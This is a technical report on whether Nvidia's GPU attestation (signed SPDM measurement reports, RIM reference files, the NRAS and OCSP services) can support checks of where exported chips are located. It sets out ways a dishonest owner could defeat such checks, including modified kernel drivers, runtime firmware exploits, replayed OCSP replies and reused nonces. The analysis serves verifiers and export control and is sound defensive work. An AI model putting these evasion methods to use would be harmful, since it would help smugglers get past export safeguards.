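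Outsiders still have to trust Nvidia to protect the private keys it holds. A thief with a firmware-signing key could make altered firmware start, but its measurement would still be missing from Nvidia's published list. The theft of an intermediate certificate key would be far worse for a location check, because the thief could certify keys for GPUs that do not exist and choose the measurements they appear to report.

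Nvidia could also deliberately sign altered firmware, for instance under a government order, and add its measurement to the published list. The GPU's attestation report would then match the list, and even a foreign government running its own verifier would not notice the change. Such a government would therefore probably want to inspect the firmware.

#### The fused secret

Software has few obvious ways to reach the fused secrets. According to the patents, only SEC2 can read the device identity key. Nertney says the GPU disables its hardware debugging port in CC mode, but this assurance does not cover GPUs in normal mode. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to cause an error they can exploit.

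Their slides claim that Hopper's cryptography meets Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard with four levels. Level 2 requires that physical tampering leave visible evidence, and Level 3 adds stronger physical barriers. Visible evidence helps a customer who can inspect the chip, but a location verifier who only exchanges messages with the chip will not see it.

The premise that the fused secret stays secret has the least support when the GPU's owner is the suspect. Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what it claims to protect against, and Nertney and Mandakolathur keep that exclusion for Blackwell. An owner who extracted the fused secret could combine it with the publicly known measurement of a genuine release and compute the attestation key on an ordinary computer. The owner could then sign reports showing genuine firmware for that GPU, whatever firmware it was running,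 or after sending it abroad. Each extraction would compromise only one GPU if the fused secrets differ from chip to chip.

#### The order of measurement

Firmware that measures itself can report a false result. In a measured boot, the code already running therefore hashes the next piece of code and records the hash before starting it. NVIDIA's post lists measured boot as new in Hopper.

The record also has to survive whatever runs next. According to the forum thread, the GPU keeps its measurements in hardware registers that firmware can "extend". Extending a register usually means hashing its old value together with the new measurement:

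**new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)**

Suppose a register holds 0 and the GPU extends it with 77b0, the hash of the altered firmware. That firmware can add further measurements, but it cannot return the register to 0 or find a measurement that produces the value the register would have held after being extended with 9c41, the hash of the original firmware. Only a reset clears the register, and after a reset the GPU measures everything again.

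Nvidia also says that hardware prevents anyone from changing firmware between loading and the next reset. If so, a measurement taken at start-up stays accurate until that reset, even if it is months later. This partly answers the worry that measurements become outdated, though an attacker could still exploit a bug in the running code.

The evidence for this premise is mostly Nvidia's own statements. The driver's messages show what the host sends to the GPU and when, but not when the GPU hashes it. For SEC2, even the existence of a signature check is a guess, so a cautious verifier should not assume that the GPU measures SEC2's firmware before running it.

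### Which processor signs the report

According to the forum thread, the GSP handles attestation, whereas the patents assign it to SEC2 and the 2023 talk assigns it to the FSP. In the thread's account, one partition of the GSP's software reads SPDM requests and writes the replies, and a separate partition signs them.

Two guesses might reconcile the accounts. The FSP could prepare the keys at start-up, and the GSP could use them later to sign reports. The patents may also describe an older design, since the talk's diagram of an Ampere GPU includes SEC2 but no FSP.

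The disagreement over which processor signs the reports matters little to a tenant, but more to someone asking whether altered firmware could go undetected. The FSP's firmware comes from flash memory that the external chip may guard, while the GSP's comes from the owner's disk. If the GSP signs the reports, altered firmware on the GSP would run on the same processor as the signing code. The verifier would then depend on the separation between the partitions and on a certificate that records which firmware the attestation key came from.

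### What changes on Blackwell

On the H100, the GSP starts SEC2. Gu and colleagues found that on Blackwell, SEC2 can also start the GSP. When it does, something other than the GSP has to check SEC2's firmware first. SEC2's firmware would also matter more to a verifier, because a fault in it could affect everything the GSP runs afterwards.

The Linux kernel documentation, which describes Hopper and Blackwell together, says SEC2 has no part in starting the GSP on either. It also warns that its contents may change. The two accounts could both be right if Blackwell has two start-up routes and the documentation covers only one. Gu and colleagues tested only H100s, which are Hopper GPUs, so their experiments do not show how Blackwell starts the GSP.

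Nertney and Mandakolathur promise in general terms that both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and that nobody can change that firmware until the next reset. A verifier that accepts those promises can extend the argument about altered firmware to Blackwell, but it has less independent evidence than for Hopper of the order in which the processors check one another.

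## What the GPU's report covers and what it leaves out

Start-up measurements help a location verifier only if they cover the code that produces the location answer. Nvidia's reports cover firmware and settings inside the GPU but not the kernel driver, even though every report passes through the driver on its way to the verifier.

### The contents of a report

The documentation for Nvidia's open-source verifier, a Python program that parses and checks a report, describes the report as an SPDM 1.1 measurement response. This is strong evidence that the GPUs use version 1.1, although the documentation doesn't distinguish Hopper from Blackwell. Under version 1.1, Nvidia has to convey device mode, and probably version numbers, without DMTF's standard categories.

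Gu and colleagues captured reports from an H100 by intercepting functions in the driver and in Nvidia's attestation tools. A report contains 64 measurement records and an opaque block. Each record contains a code for the measurement specification, a size, and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The opaque block is the vendor's field, and it names the driver and VBIOS releases. The verifier needs these names to look up the expected values.

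The attestation key's certificate also contains a firmware identifier. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the statements that a verdict from Nvidia's verifiers can contain, includes one on whether this identifier matches the report. This comparison should catch altered firmware that misreports its own hash.

### Which record measures what

Public sources place the VBIOS, the driver-loaded firmware and the fuses among the 64 records. A reply in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* names all three. Nvidia also explains that the memory channel repair, which changes a Hopper GPU's measurements, works by setting fuses, so at least one record must depend on them.

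Nvidia has not published a list matching each record to a component, and its RIM files, which contain the expected values, use generic names such as Measurement_1. Nvidia issues one RIM file for each VBIOS release and another for each driver release, and its verifier checks that the two don't both have an active measurement at the same index. An outsider can therefore tell which file a record is checked against, but not what the record measures. The driver's file may cover more than the driver. Older driver releases fail to recognise the values from a repaired GPU, which suggests that some values in the file depend on fuses.

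Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that GPU attestation can fail with a mismatch at index 9. Fully stopping and restarting the virtual machine gets around the fault, but rebooting from inside the machine does not. Google doesn't explain what the record at index 9 measures. It might depend on a setting that survives a reboot, or the full restart might give the customer a different GPU. If a suspect owner's report had the same mismatch, a location verifier would struggle to tell tampering from this known fault.

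Nvidia does publish a description of each record for some of its other products. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains the records for the ConnectX-8 network card. Index 11 holds a hash of the card's network firmware, and index 12 holds a hash of its hardware configuration. Index 14 shows whether anyone has applied a debugging token since the last reset and whether one is in use now. Under SPDM 1.1, the card also returns 31 reserved records, numbered 19 to 49, which all contain the same filler value. Some of the GPU's 64 records may be fillers too, so the number of records does not reliably indicate how much of the chip they cover.

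CENSUS's *challenging the boundaries of cc* describes an outside test of H100s with Intel processors on Google's cloud. The main attestation steps worked as expected, but outsiders could not independently verify some of the firmware that trust in the system depends on. For the GPU, a match shows that a record has the value Nvidia expects, but a foreign government would have to ask Nvidia what that value stands for.

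### Settings in the verdict

Nvidia's verdict lists some settings, so a location verifier can learn them without decoding the records. Intel (2026) gives a sample verdict for Blackwell GPUs in its documentation for Trust Authority, a cloud service that can check a CPU and its GPUs together.

| Setting | Value in Intel's sample | What a location verifier could learn |
|---|---|---|
| GPU model | GB100 | The type of chip |
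| Driver release | 590.48.01 | The age of the driver-loaded firmware |
| VBIOS release | 97.00.D9.00.35 | The age of the firmware in flash memory |
| Secure boot | On | Whether the GPU enforces its start-up checks |
| Debug facilities | Disabled | Whether someone could use them to change running code |
| CC mode | Not listed | Nothing |

NVIDIA doesn't explain how its verifiers determine the secure boot and debug values. The verifiers might read these values from particular records or infer them from a full match with the expected measurements. If they infer them, the two values add no information beyond the match.

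The report's most important omission is whether the GPU is in CC mode. Nvidia's assurance that the GPU disables its hardware debugging port applies only in that mode, and the owner can switch the mode off. Gu and colleagues explain that a small memory chip attached to the GPU can store the setting, which takes effect at the next reset. One of the undocumented records may reflect the mode, but a valid report is not evidence that the GPU is in CC mode, because Nvidia's current attestation toolkit also works with GPUs outside it. The driver can also report the mode, but a suspect owner controls the driver.

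### The modified kernel module

While tracing Hopper's attestation process, the developer who started the forum thread discovered by accident that the report leaves out the kernel driver. In that process, software generates a nonce and requests a report from Nvidia's management library, the library passes the request to the kernel driver, and the driver requests signed measurements from the GSP.

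He saw in the source code of Nvidia's tools that the measurements fell into two groups, driver and VBIOS. The VBIOS group made sense to him because those measurements come directly from the GPU, but he could not see how the GPU's report would include measurements of the driver.

He then compiled and loaded a modified module while investigating something else. If his assumption had been right, the modification would have changed the module's hash and made the comparison fail, but the comparison passed. He asked on the forum whether he had overlooked a step, what the driver values referred to, and whether he could reproduce them without querying a GPU.

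According to the reply, "driver" here means the firmware that the driver loads, which the GPU measures and signs for along with the VBIOS and the fuses. The reply also states that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." The reply does not address the question about reproducing the values.

A verdict that lists driver release 590.48.01 therefore identifies the firmware that came with that release. The kernel driver on the same machine could be Nvidia's own or a version the owner has modified and compiled.

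The explanation of the driver measurements is best treated as informed but unofficial, because it is unclear whether the person who gave it speaks for Nvidia. They refer to the company only by name, and they say the firmware files are "presumably" part of the virtual machine's measurement. In another thread on the forum, *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*, someone replies as "we" and mentions "one of our engineers", which is better evidence that they speak for the company.

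The experiment doesn't depend on who replied, and other evidence is consistent with it. Gu and colleagues also added code to the kernel driver and still obtained signed reports, although they don't say whether those reports matched the expected values. Google Cloud uses different mechanisms to verify the driver and the GPU.

### What an owner can change without changing the report

The GPU's report also doesn't cover the operating system, the monitoring agent, or any program that relays messages from a landmark, all of which run on the CPU. Nor does it cover the network path, which is outside the server. An owner can alter any of these and the GPU will still return the expected measurements.

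How much an altered driver helps a smuggler depends on which code responds to the location check. If measured firmware in the GPU signs the landmark's challenge with a key that never leaves the chip, the driver could delay the challenge, drop it or send it to a different GPU, but it could not create the signature. A delay would only make the GPU appear farther from the landmark.

Now suppose a program on the CPU asks the driver for the GPU's identity and then produces the answer. The owner could alter the driver to return any identity, or alter the program to send any answer, and the GPU's report would still pass, so attesting the GPU would add very little to the location check.

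The firmware update that Avellar and Grunewald propose could avoid this problem if Nvidia puts the code that answers location checks in the VBIOS or the driver-loaded firmware, and one of the 64 records covers that code. The code would also have to be safe against any command the driver might send. For example, if the driver could make the GPU sign an arbitrary message with the location key, a smuggler could use that command to forge answers without altering any firmware.

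Attestation covers the code but not the commands sent to it. Gu and colleagues found that even in CC mode, the host can see and change some of the data that organises the queue of commands between the driver and the GSP. An attacker on the host could repeat, skip or reorder commands without being able to read them. Interfering is easier for a suspect owner who controls the driver, since he can send the GSP any commands he likes.

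A failed report doesn't stop the GPU from working. In CC mode, someone has to mark the GPU as ready before it accepts work, and NVIDIA's toolkit does not do this automatically after attestation. A tenant can use this step to keep data off a GPU that fails attestation, but an owner who is also the tenant can mark the GPU as ready even if it fails.

### How CPU attestation can cover the driver

Some Intel and AMD processors can produce signed reports about a confidential VM, and these can cover the software that the GPU's report leaves out. Google Cloud describes how this works with Intel TDX. The CPU measures the VM's initial firmware into one register. Measurements of the remaining boot stages go into further registers, and software in the VM can add measurements of ordinary programs to one of these. A verifier then gets a signed copy of the registers.

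The kernel driver is a file on the virtual machine's disk, so measuring the boot stages does not necessarily cover it. The developer on the forum suggested two Linux features that could cover it. IMA records hashes of files as the system uses them, and dm-verity checks everything it reads from a disk against a single root hash.

Suppose the root hash of an approved disk is 4f20, and the virtual machine's measured start-up settings include it. If the owner replaces the kernel driver on the disk, the changed data no longer matches 4f20 and Linux will not read it. If he also changes the expected root hash to 88b1, the start-up measurement changes and the verifier can see the difference in the CPU's report. The same root hash can cover the monitoring agent and Nvidia's firmware files if they are on that disk.

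Google Cloud recommends a simpler method, Secure Boot for the virtual machine (not the GPU), which loads only GPU drivers signed by the Linux distribution. Tenants can switch it on themselves, but a location verifier would need evidence from the CPU's side that the owner had done so. The signature check alone would not show which signed driver was running.

Intel's Trust Authority combines CPU and GPU attestation. Its client software collects evidence about the confidential VM from the CPU and evidence about the GPU from the GPU's driver. Intel checks the CPU's evidence and forwards the GPU's to Nvidia's service, then issues a single token containing both verdicts. Intel recommends this combination and warns that checking the GPU alone is not a complete solution for confidential computing.

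Nvidia's tools mostly leave CPU attestation to others. In the forum thread about an AMD processor, a user's H100 passed its check but the CPU's attestation failed. The person replying as "we" said they did not directly support CPU attestation and that an engineer had provided the application as a courtesy.

A location check that uses the CPU's report also needs reference values for the virtual machine. The owner normally chooses the operating system and other software, so there is no single correct measurement. Someone would have to approve one or more disk images, and the owner would have to run one of them in the virtual machine that controls the GPU. Many owners would probably object to an outsider approving the system they use to train their models. They could run an approved image only during the location check, but then the CPU's report would not cover what ran before or afterwards.

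CPU attestation also has weaknesses. Gu and colleagues cite a series of published flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential computing, which the companies have to fix with firmware and microcode updates. They also warn that compromising the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection. Physical attacks on the CPU are a further risk when the owner is the suspect. An owner could also obstruct the check because, as Google Cloud notes, a host can restrict a virtual machine's access to the AMD processor that signs its reports.

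An ordinary host has no confidential VM to attest. NVIDIA's toolkit can still obtain a report from a supported GPU, but the owner can change the kernel driver in memory. A TPM, a security chip found on many servers, can record what the machine loaded at start-up, but it does not isolate the software afterwards. A location verifier should therefore assume that the owner of such a server controls everything on the CPU.

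### Firmware at start-up and firmware hours later

NVIDIA calls the values in a GPU's report "runtime measurements" to distinguish them from the expected values in its RIM files. According to the available descriptions, the GPU hashes its firmware as it loads and keeps the result until the next reset, rather than hashing it again for each report.

Suppose the GPU's genuine firmware has the hash 9c41 and contains a bug that lets a malformed command insert new code.

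| Time | What happens | Hash in a report | Code running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The GPU resets and loads its firmware | 9c41 | Genuine |
| 14:00 | The owner exploits the bug | 9c41 | Altered |
| 15:00 | The location verifier sends a new nonce | 9c41 | Altered |
| 18:00 | The owner resets the GPU | 9c41 | Genuine |

The report at 15:00 has a fresh nonce, a valid signature and the expected hash. The verifier cannot distinguish it from a report made at 10:00. Demanding a reset just before the check would remove the inserted code, but the owner could exploit the bug again as soon as the firmware loads.

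The report would still show the firmware's version. If Nvidia has disclosed the bug, a location verifier can see that the GPU is running a vulnerable release and reject the GPU, even without knowing whether the owner has exploited the bug. If only the owner knows about the bug, the verifier can't tell from the version that the firmware is vulnerable. Permanent changes to the flash memory or the fuses might appear in a report after the next reset, but an owner who only wants to interfere with a location check doesn't need to make any.

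A bug that let the owner copy the attestation key would be more serious. The copy would still work after a reset, because the same firmware gives the same key. The owner could sign reports on an ordinary computer, with any nonce, for as long as the verifier accepted that firmware release. Nvidia could fix the bug in a new release, which would give the GPU a new key, but the verifier would then have to stop accepting the old one. Nvidia has not published enough detail to show whether a firmware bug could expose the key in this way.

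Researchers have demonstrated code injection attacks on Nvidia GPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, such attacks usually require direct access to the GPU, which a suspect owner has. The demonstrations are a reason to take run-time attacks seriously, but they don't show that anyone has taken over the GSP's firmware while it was running.

CPU attestation has the same limitation. A measurement of the kernel driver shows which file the virtual machine loaded, but an attacker can later exploit a bug in the driver without changing that measurement.

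### Coverage by component

The entries for the CPU apply only to software inside a confidential VM whose owner has set up the necessary measurements.

| Component | What measures it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| VBIOS | GPU | Nvidia has not identified the records |
| Driver-loaded firmware | GPU; also the CPU if the files are on a measured disk | Nvidia has not identified the records, and coverage of SEC2's firmware is unconfirmed |
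| Fuses and hardware configuration | GPU, at least in part | Nvidia has not listed which settings the records cover |
| CC mode | Unknown | Nvidia's verdict does not list it |
| Kernel driver | CPU | Neither on an ordinary host |
| Virtual machine's operating system | CPU | The verifier needs reference values for the approved image |
| Monitoring agent | CPU, if it runs inside the virtual machine | Neither if it runs on the host |
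| Host's operating system | Neither | Confidential computing treats it as untrusted |
| Commands sent to the GPU | Neither | The firmware has to be safe against any sequence |
| Code changed in memory after loading | Neither | At most, the version shows that a known bug is present |
| Network path | Neither | The owner can delay, block or redirect messages |

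## How Nvidia's services judge a report

To judge a GPU's report, someone has to compare the hashes in it with the values Nvidia expects. Nvidia publishes those values through its RIM Service and reports whether a certificate has been revoked through its OCSP service. It also runs the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which does the whole comparison and returns a signed result. According to Nvidia's change log, *Releases*, NRAS launched for the H100 in July 2023 and added support for Blackwell in January 2025.

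### One verification from start to finish

Gu and colleagues describe the sequence for an H100, and *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on a platform for confidential AI, gives the same order:

1. The verifier checks the GPU's certificate chain against its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate. It asks the OCSP service whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain.
2. It checks the report's signature using the attestation key's certificate, and checks that the report contains the nonce it sent.
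3. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report's opaque block.
4. It downloads the RIM for that driver release and the RIM for that VBIOS release.
5. It checks each RIM's format, certificate chain and signature.
6. It compares the measurements in the report with the values that the two RIMs permit.

Step 1 matters more for GPUs than for websites, whose certificates expire within months. The GPU's certificates in Intel's sample verdict last until 9999, as DMTF recommends, so in practice they stay valid unless revoked. The OCSP service replies that a certificate is good, revoked or unknown, and signs the reply. An owner who controls the connection could record a "good" reply and replay it after Nvidia revokes the certificate. A nonce in the OCSP request prevents this, but Nvidia's *API Documentation* lists it as optional and omits it from the sample command. A location verifier that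 writes its own software should include a nonce.

For step 4, the verifier has to turn the versions it has read into the name of a file. A wiki page of the IETF, the Internet's main standards body, shows how to get the full list of names from the RIM Service and then download a file by name. Two of the names below come from that page. The third comes from the forum thread *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*

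| RIM identifier | Covers | Release |
|---|---|---|
| NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 | Driver-loaded firmware for the GH100, the chip in the H100 | 535.104.05 |
| NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001 | A VBIOS | 96.00.5E.00.01 |
| NV_GPU_VBIOS_G520_0280_895_9600BC0002 | A VBIOS for the H200 | 96.00.BC.00.02 |

The last part of a VBIOS identifier is the release number without its dots. The three codes before it differ between the two examples, so they presumably identify the board and the variant of the chip. The chip's name and the release are enough to identify a driver RIM.

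Because Nvidia signs each RIM, a verifier can accept a copy from anyone, even the owner. If the owner edits the list of permitted values, the signature no longer matches. If they supply a genuine RIM for a different release, the verifier detects that the release in the file differs from the one in the report.

In step 6, a RIM can permit several values for the same measurement. Suppose the imaginary device from earlier normally reports 9c41 but reports d07f after an authorised repair. Its maker can list both, and the device passes with either. Something like this probably explains how newer Nvidia drivers accept Hopper GPUs with repaired memory.

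A full match may not cover all 64 records. NVIDIA allows only one of the two RIMs to have an "active" measurement at any index, which implies that some entries are inactive. For other parts of its servers, such as the security chips on the board, NVIDIA (2026) tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value. If the GPU verifiers do the same, a change in a record with no reference value would not cause a failure.

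Nvidia lists the kinds of things the RIMs cover: hardware configuration, firmware and VBIOS, the hardware's state during start-up, "runtime / dynamic states", the driver's microcode, and signed opaque data. The runtime states could include settings that change after start-up, such as CC mode, but Nvidia doesn't define them. Nvidia's *Known Issues* is more specific about one server platform, where measurement 4 starts from a hash of the FSP's first firmware and the hardware then adds further information about its state. The document includes this measurement because of a problem with the matching reference value, so Nvidia's expected values sometimes need correcting.

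### What the signed verdict contains

According to NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V3*, a request to NRAS contains a nonce of 64 hexadecimal characters, the GPU's architecture, and the evidence and certificates for each GPU. The evidence is the SPDM request and the GPU's response to it. NRAS returns a set of tokens, which are signed lists of statements called claims. NVIDIA says one token gives the overall result and a separate token gives the details for each GPU. The overall token also contains a hash of each GPU's details, so nobody can swap in the details of another GPU.

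The table compares Intel's sample for a Blackwell GPU with a real failure on an H100. A Google Cloud customer posted the failure on the GitHub page for Nvidia's attestation tools (lripoll96 (2026), in *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*). The customer ran Nvidia's local verifier rather than NRAS, but the claims have the same names and meanings in both.

| Claim | Blackwell sample | H100 failure |
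|---|---|---|
| Overall result | True | False |
| Nonce in the report matches | True | True |
| Report's signature is valid | True | True |
| Status of the GPU's certificates | Good | Good |
| Driver release | 590.48.01 | 580.126.09 |
| VBIOS release | 97.00.D9.00.35 | 96.00.CF.00.01 |
| RIM signatures are valid | True | True |
| Status of the RIMs' certificates | Good | Good |
| Measurement result | Success | Fail |
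| Mismatched measurements | None | Index 9 |
| Secure boot | On | No value |
| Debug facilities | Disabled | No value |

The H100 failed because its measurement at index 9 began c80a, while the RIM permitted a value beginning 4b3e. The GPU was genuine, its signed report was fresh, and Nvidia had published RIMs for both of its releases. The GPU had passed the day before, after a full stop and start, but failed once the virtual machine rebooted. It had reported the same wrong value eleven days earlier, also after a reboot. That pattern fits the fault Google Cloud warns about much better than tampering. The customer asked what index 9 measures, because the output labels it only "Firmware".

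The failed check also returned no value for secure boot or debug facilities, which lripoll96 attributes to a bug that Nvidia already knows about. The missing values could also mean that the verifier derives both from a full match.

### What to read besides pass or fail

A location verifier that looks only at the overall result could accept an old report. NRAS compares the nonce in the report with the nonce in the request, and whoever sends the request supplies both. Suppose the location verifier sends the nonce c903 to an owner who has rolled back his firmware since last month. He submits last month's report to NRAS with last month's nonce, 5518. The nonces match, so NRAS can return a newly signed token with a passing result. The token also includes the nonce NRAS used, which the location verifier has to compare with c903. Alternatively, it can collect the report from the owner and submit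 it to NRAS itself with c903.

The verifier also has to check the token's signature, since an owner can fake a passing result on any computer. It also needs each GPU's model and unique identifier, which are in the token, because a single overall result can cover up to eight GPUs. A passing overall result shows that the evidence for every GPU was in order, but not that the evidence came from the GPUs the verifier asked about.

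The driver and VBIOS releases need to be checked separately because old releases still have valid RIMs. A warning claim appears when Nvidia has put a certificate on hold, which can also reflect the firmware's release status. When a check fails, the list of mismatched measurements helps distinguish a known fault from an unfamiliar one.

Older versions of the claims combine several checks into one true-or-false answer. In version 2.0, for example, a single claim covers whether the GPU's certificates have expired, whether Nvidia has revoked them, and whether the firmware identifier matches the report. A location verifier should request version 3.0, which NRAS has offered since April 2025, because it reports these checks separately.

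### Three ways to get a verdict

Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the company's own service. The other options are to run Nvidia's verifier oneself or to use another company's service.

| | NRAS | Local verifier | Intel Trust Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | Nvidia | Whoever runs the program | Nvidia by default, or Intel's local component |
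| Who learns which GPU it is | Nvidia | Whoever runs the program, and Nvidia through OCSP | Intel and Nvidia |
| If Nvidia's services are unreachable | No verdict | No full check without stored copies of the RIMs and OCSP replies | No token by default |
| Who must be trusted | Nvidia for the chip, the reference values and the verdict | Nvidia for the chip and the reference values, and whoever runs the program | Nvidia for the chip and the reference values, Intel for the token, and Nvidia or Intel for the comparison |

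#### NRAS

A location verifier has the least work to do if it uses NRAS. Nvidia runs NRAS inside a secure enclave, an isolated environment that can produce its own attestation reports. The enclave protects NRAS from intruders, but it gives outsiders assurance about Nvidia itself only if they can check the enclave's report and know what the code inside does. Nvidia collects the requester's IP address and the GPU's unique identity, and promises to delete them when it no longer needs them.

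The free version would not support an official location check. NVIDIA (2025) limits it to testing, development and research, and offers no service guarantee. NVIDIA also announced that it would require an access key from August 2025 and slow down requests without one.

#### The local verifier

Nvidia's open-source verifier does the comparison on the user's machine. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that it still gets the RIMs and certificate statuses from Nvidia. A request for a RIM reveals only which release the verifier is checking, but an OCSP request for a certificate's status identifies that certificate, and the GPU's own certificate identifies a particular GPU. A government that ran the verifier itself would therefore still reveal to Nvidia which GPUs it was checking.

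In Nvidia's design, the local verifier collects the report and checks it on the same machine. That suits a tenant, but if the owner is the suspect, the location verifier has to check the report on its own server and take only the signed report and certificates from the owner. Intel's service already separates collecting the report from checking it. Nvidia discourages standalone use of its verifier in production and recommends using its software development kit instead, which can also run on a government's server.

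For sites without an Internet connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers Trust Outpost, which requires an agreement with Nvidia and stores RIMs and OCSP replies on the customer's premises. A stored OCSP reply can be out of date, so a verifier could accept a GPU after Nvidia has revoked its certificate. A user's proposal on Nvidia's GitHub page, *[Feature Request] Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, says Nvidia has not documented how often to refresh stored copies or who should control them. A location verifier should control the copies itself, because a suspect owner would have a reason to keep old ones.

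Working offline matters less for a location check than for a tenant with secret data. The GPU must be connected to the network to answer landmarks, and the server that checks its report can be somewhere else with its own connection.

#### Third-party services

By default, Intel Trust Authority depends on NRAS for the GPU's part of its combined verdict. If NRAS is down, Intel issues no token, and if NRAS is slow, the nonce may expire before the check finishes. Intel's optional local component removes the need to call NRAS for each verdict, but it still relies on Nvidia for the RIMs and certificate statuses. Intel therefore does its own comparison, but against the same expected values that NRAS uses.

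A customer can also host a key broker, a server that releases a decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. Trustee, from the open-source Confidential Containers project, is one example. In Nvidia's template for this kind of deployment (*Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*), the machine connects to the broker and to Nvidia's source of reference data, or to a local copy of it. The customer decides whether the machine passes, but the expected values again come from Nvidia.

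Engineers at Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia are drafting a common format for verdicts that cover a CPU and a GPU together (Yeluri, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*). If services adopt it, a location verifier could more easily change providers or compare two verdicts on the same evidence.

### Should Nvidia be the judge?

The best argument for letting Nvidia judge the report is that a location verifier has to trust the company anyway. Even an independent verifier would pass altered firmware if Nvidia had signed and listed it.

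Nvidia is also well placed to publish the correct hashes, because it generates the RIMs as part of building each driver and VBIOS. The firmware is closed, so outsiders can't easily work out what a correct release should hash to. A government that maintained its own software would have to keep up with new GPUs, new claims and changes to the services, and could introduce its own bugs.

However, Nvidia also sells the chips whose locations would be checked. A failed check could embarrass a large customer or draw attention to smuggling that Nvidia had missed. There is no evidence that NRAS has ever passed a report that should have failed, but a location verifier that receives only the token could not tell if this happened. An outage, a commercial dispute or a government order could also cut off access to the service. For a foreign government, an American order may be the most serious of these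 risks, since Nvidia is subject to American law.

The strength of these objections depends on what an independent check would actually catch. Suppose a GPU reports 77b0 and Nvidia's RIM permits only 9c41:

| What goes wrong at Nvidia | Independent verifier using Nvidia's current RIM | Independent verifier with dated copies of every RIM |
|---|---|---|
| NRAS wrongly passes 77b0 | Detects it | Detects it |
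| Nvidia later adds 77b0 to the permitted values | Misses it | Notices the change |
| Nvidia permitted 77b0 from the day of release | Misses it | Misses it |
| Nvidia certifies a key that belongs to no real GPU | Misses it | Misses it |

An outside body could easily keep dated copies, because the RIM Service returns each file with its hash and the date of its last change. It could also publish its own log of those hashes. Any change it noticed might be an innocent correction, like the one for repaired memory, but Nvidia would have to explain it.

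To catch the problem in the third row, an inspector would need to read the firmware's source code, build it and confirm that the result has the published hash. An outsider can do only part of this without Nvidia's help. The IETF page shows how to download and decode the RIM for a ConnectX-7 network card with ordinary tools, but one of the RIM's five values is undocumented, and the page relies on an explanation given for a different Nvidia product.

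*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) objects that Nvidia's attestation depends on trust in the company's key hierarchy and does not address where the machine is. It proposes instead identifying a GPU from small differences in the timing of its memory. This could provide independent evidence about which chip is present, but it does not show whether the firmware is genuine.

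An American export agency should probably run its own verifier on reports it collects itself, keep every RIM, and use NRAS as a second opinion. The verifier's code is already public, and by running it the agency avoids having to take Nvidia's verdict on faith. This would not satisfy a government that distrusts Nvidia's firmware or certificates, because Nvidia produces those whichever verifier is used.

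### What happens when a check fails

Two papers disagree about what a failed check does to the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier reports the result and the user can then choose to mark the GPU as ready for work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. If that were right, a GPU that failed could not exchange encrypted data with its host, whatever the user chose.

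Nvidia's documentation supports Gu and colleagues. When measurements do not match, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again. If the check still fails, it says to stop using the device and tell the machine's owner. This advice would be unnecessary if the GPU had already locked itself. Nvidia also lists the codes that its software returns to the calling program, including one for an overall result of false, and lripoll96's failed check returned such a code.

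The order of events is also evidence against the claim about session keys. The driver and the GPU agree on those keys while the GPU is starting, before a verifier asks for a report. The comparison then happens on a CPU or in the cloud, and no public description includes a step in which the GPU receives a signed verdict and acts on it. Asad and Grunseid make the claim in a background section of a performance study, and they state that they did not audit any security property or measure attestation. They may have been thinking of a key broker, which withholds keys until attestation succeeds, but those keys are for the customer's data or models, not the GPU's sessions. Blackwell could still contain an undocumented mechanism of this kind, but a location verifier should not rely on one.

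The party relying on the verdict therefore decides how to respond to a failure. NVFlare is Nvidia's software for training a model jointly across several organisations, and its *Confidential Computing* page explains that a participant can refuse to join a job if it does not accept another participant's token. A smuggler training a model alone has no partner who could refuse, and Nvidia's advice to inform the machine's owner does not help if the smuggler owns the machine.

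A location scheme needs its own penalties, and it needs to apply them without punishing honest owners for faults. Several kinds of failure have innocent explanations:

| Failure | Possible innocent cause | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| No matching RIM | Nvidia has not published one for that release | Require a release that has one |
| Measurement mismatch | Repaired memory with an old driver, or a reboot fault | Require an update or full restart, then a new report |
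| No reply from OCSP or the RIM Service | Network fault or outage at Nvidia | Try again from another connection |
| GPU's certificate revoked | Nvidia withdrew it because of a fault | Reject the GPU and ask Nvidia why |

The H200 thread describes an example of the first kind. The RIM Service had a file for a newer VBIOS release but not for an older one, so an H200 running the older release could not have passed, even if its owner was honest.

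Each allowance also lets a dishonest owner delay. He can blame a mismatch on the known reboot fault, promise to restart the machine, and use the extra days to move it. A deadline for producing a passing report would limit this. If the failure continued past the deadline, the verifier could treat it like a missing report and order an inspection or hold back further exports to that buyer.

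## Why genuine but outdated firmware can pass, and how to reject it

A verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions in a report and fetches the RIMs for those versions. If an owner installs an old release, the verifier compares it with that release's RIM, and every measurement matches unless someone has altered the firmware. A match shows that Nvidia made the firmware, but not that it is still safe to run.

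Old RIMs are easy to find. The IETF page lists one for driver 535.104.05 and one for VBIOS 96.00.5E.00.01. In its August release notes for confidential computing, NVIDIA (2025) paired the software with driver 580.65.06 and gave 96.00.D9 as the minimum VBIOS for an H100.

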